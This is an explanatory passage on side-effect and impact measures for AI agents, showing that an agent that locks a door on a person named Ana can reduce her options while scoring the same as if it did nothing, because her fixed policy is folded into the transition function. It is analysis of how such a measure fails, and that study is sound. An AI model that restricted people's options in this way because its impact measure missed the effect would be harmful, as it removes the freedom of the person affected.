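A rewardless MDP has only one set of actions. If other people are present, the model has to treat their behaviour as part of the environment. Suppose the next state really depends on the agent's action $a$ and Ana's action $b$, with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$, and Ana chooses her action according to a policy $\pi_h$. The transition function of the MDP is then

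$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_h(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The sum leaves out anything Ana could do but doesn't. Suppose she is reading in the near room and her policy is to stay there. Her position then never changes, whether or not the door is locked. For the agent, either way, a reward for her being in the far room has an attainable value of 0, and a reward for her being in the near room has an attainable value of 10. Locking the door doesn't change either value, but it lowers Ana's own attainable value for being in the far room from 9 to 0.

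Adding more auxiliary rewards can't solve this. In a deterministic environment, the attainable values for all rewards determine only the transition function that results once Ana's policy is fixed. A room that she chooses not to leave and a room that she can't leave may have the same transition function. If they do, every measure that uses only the agent's actions gives them the same score.

To distinguish the two rooms, the designer has to keep Ana's actions separate from the agent's and specify how she would behave if she had other goals. Heitzig and Potham's model includes both. The designer doesn't need to know what Ana wants, but does have to identify her as an agent and predict what she would do in situations that may never have arisen. For example, if Ana has never tried the door, her past behavior doesn't show whether she could open it.
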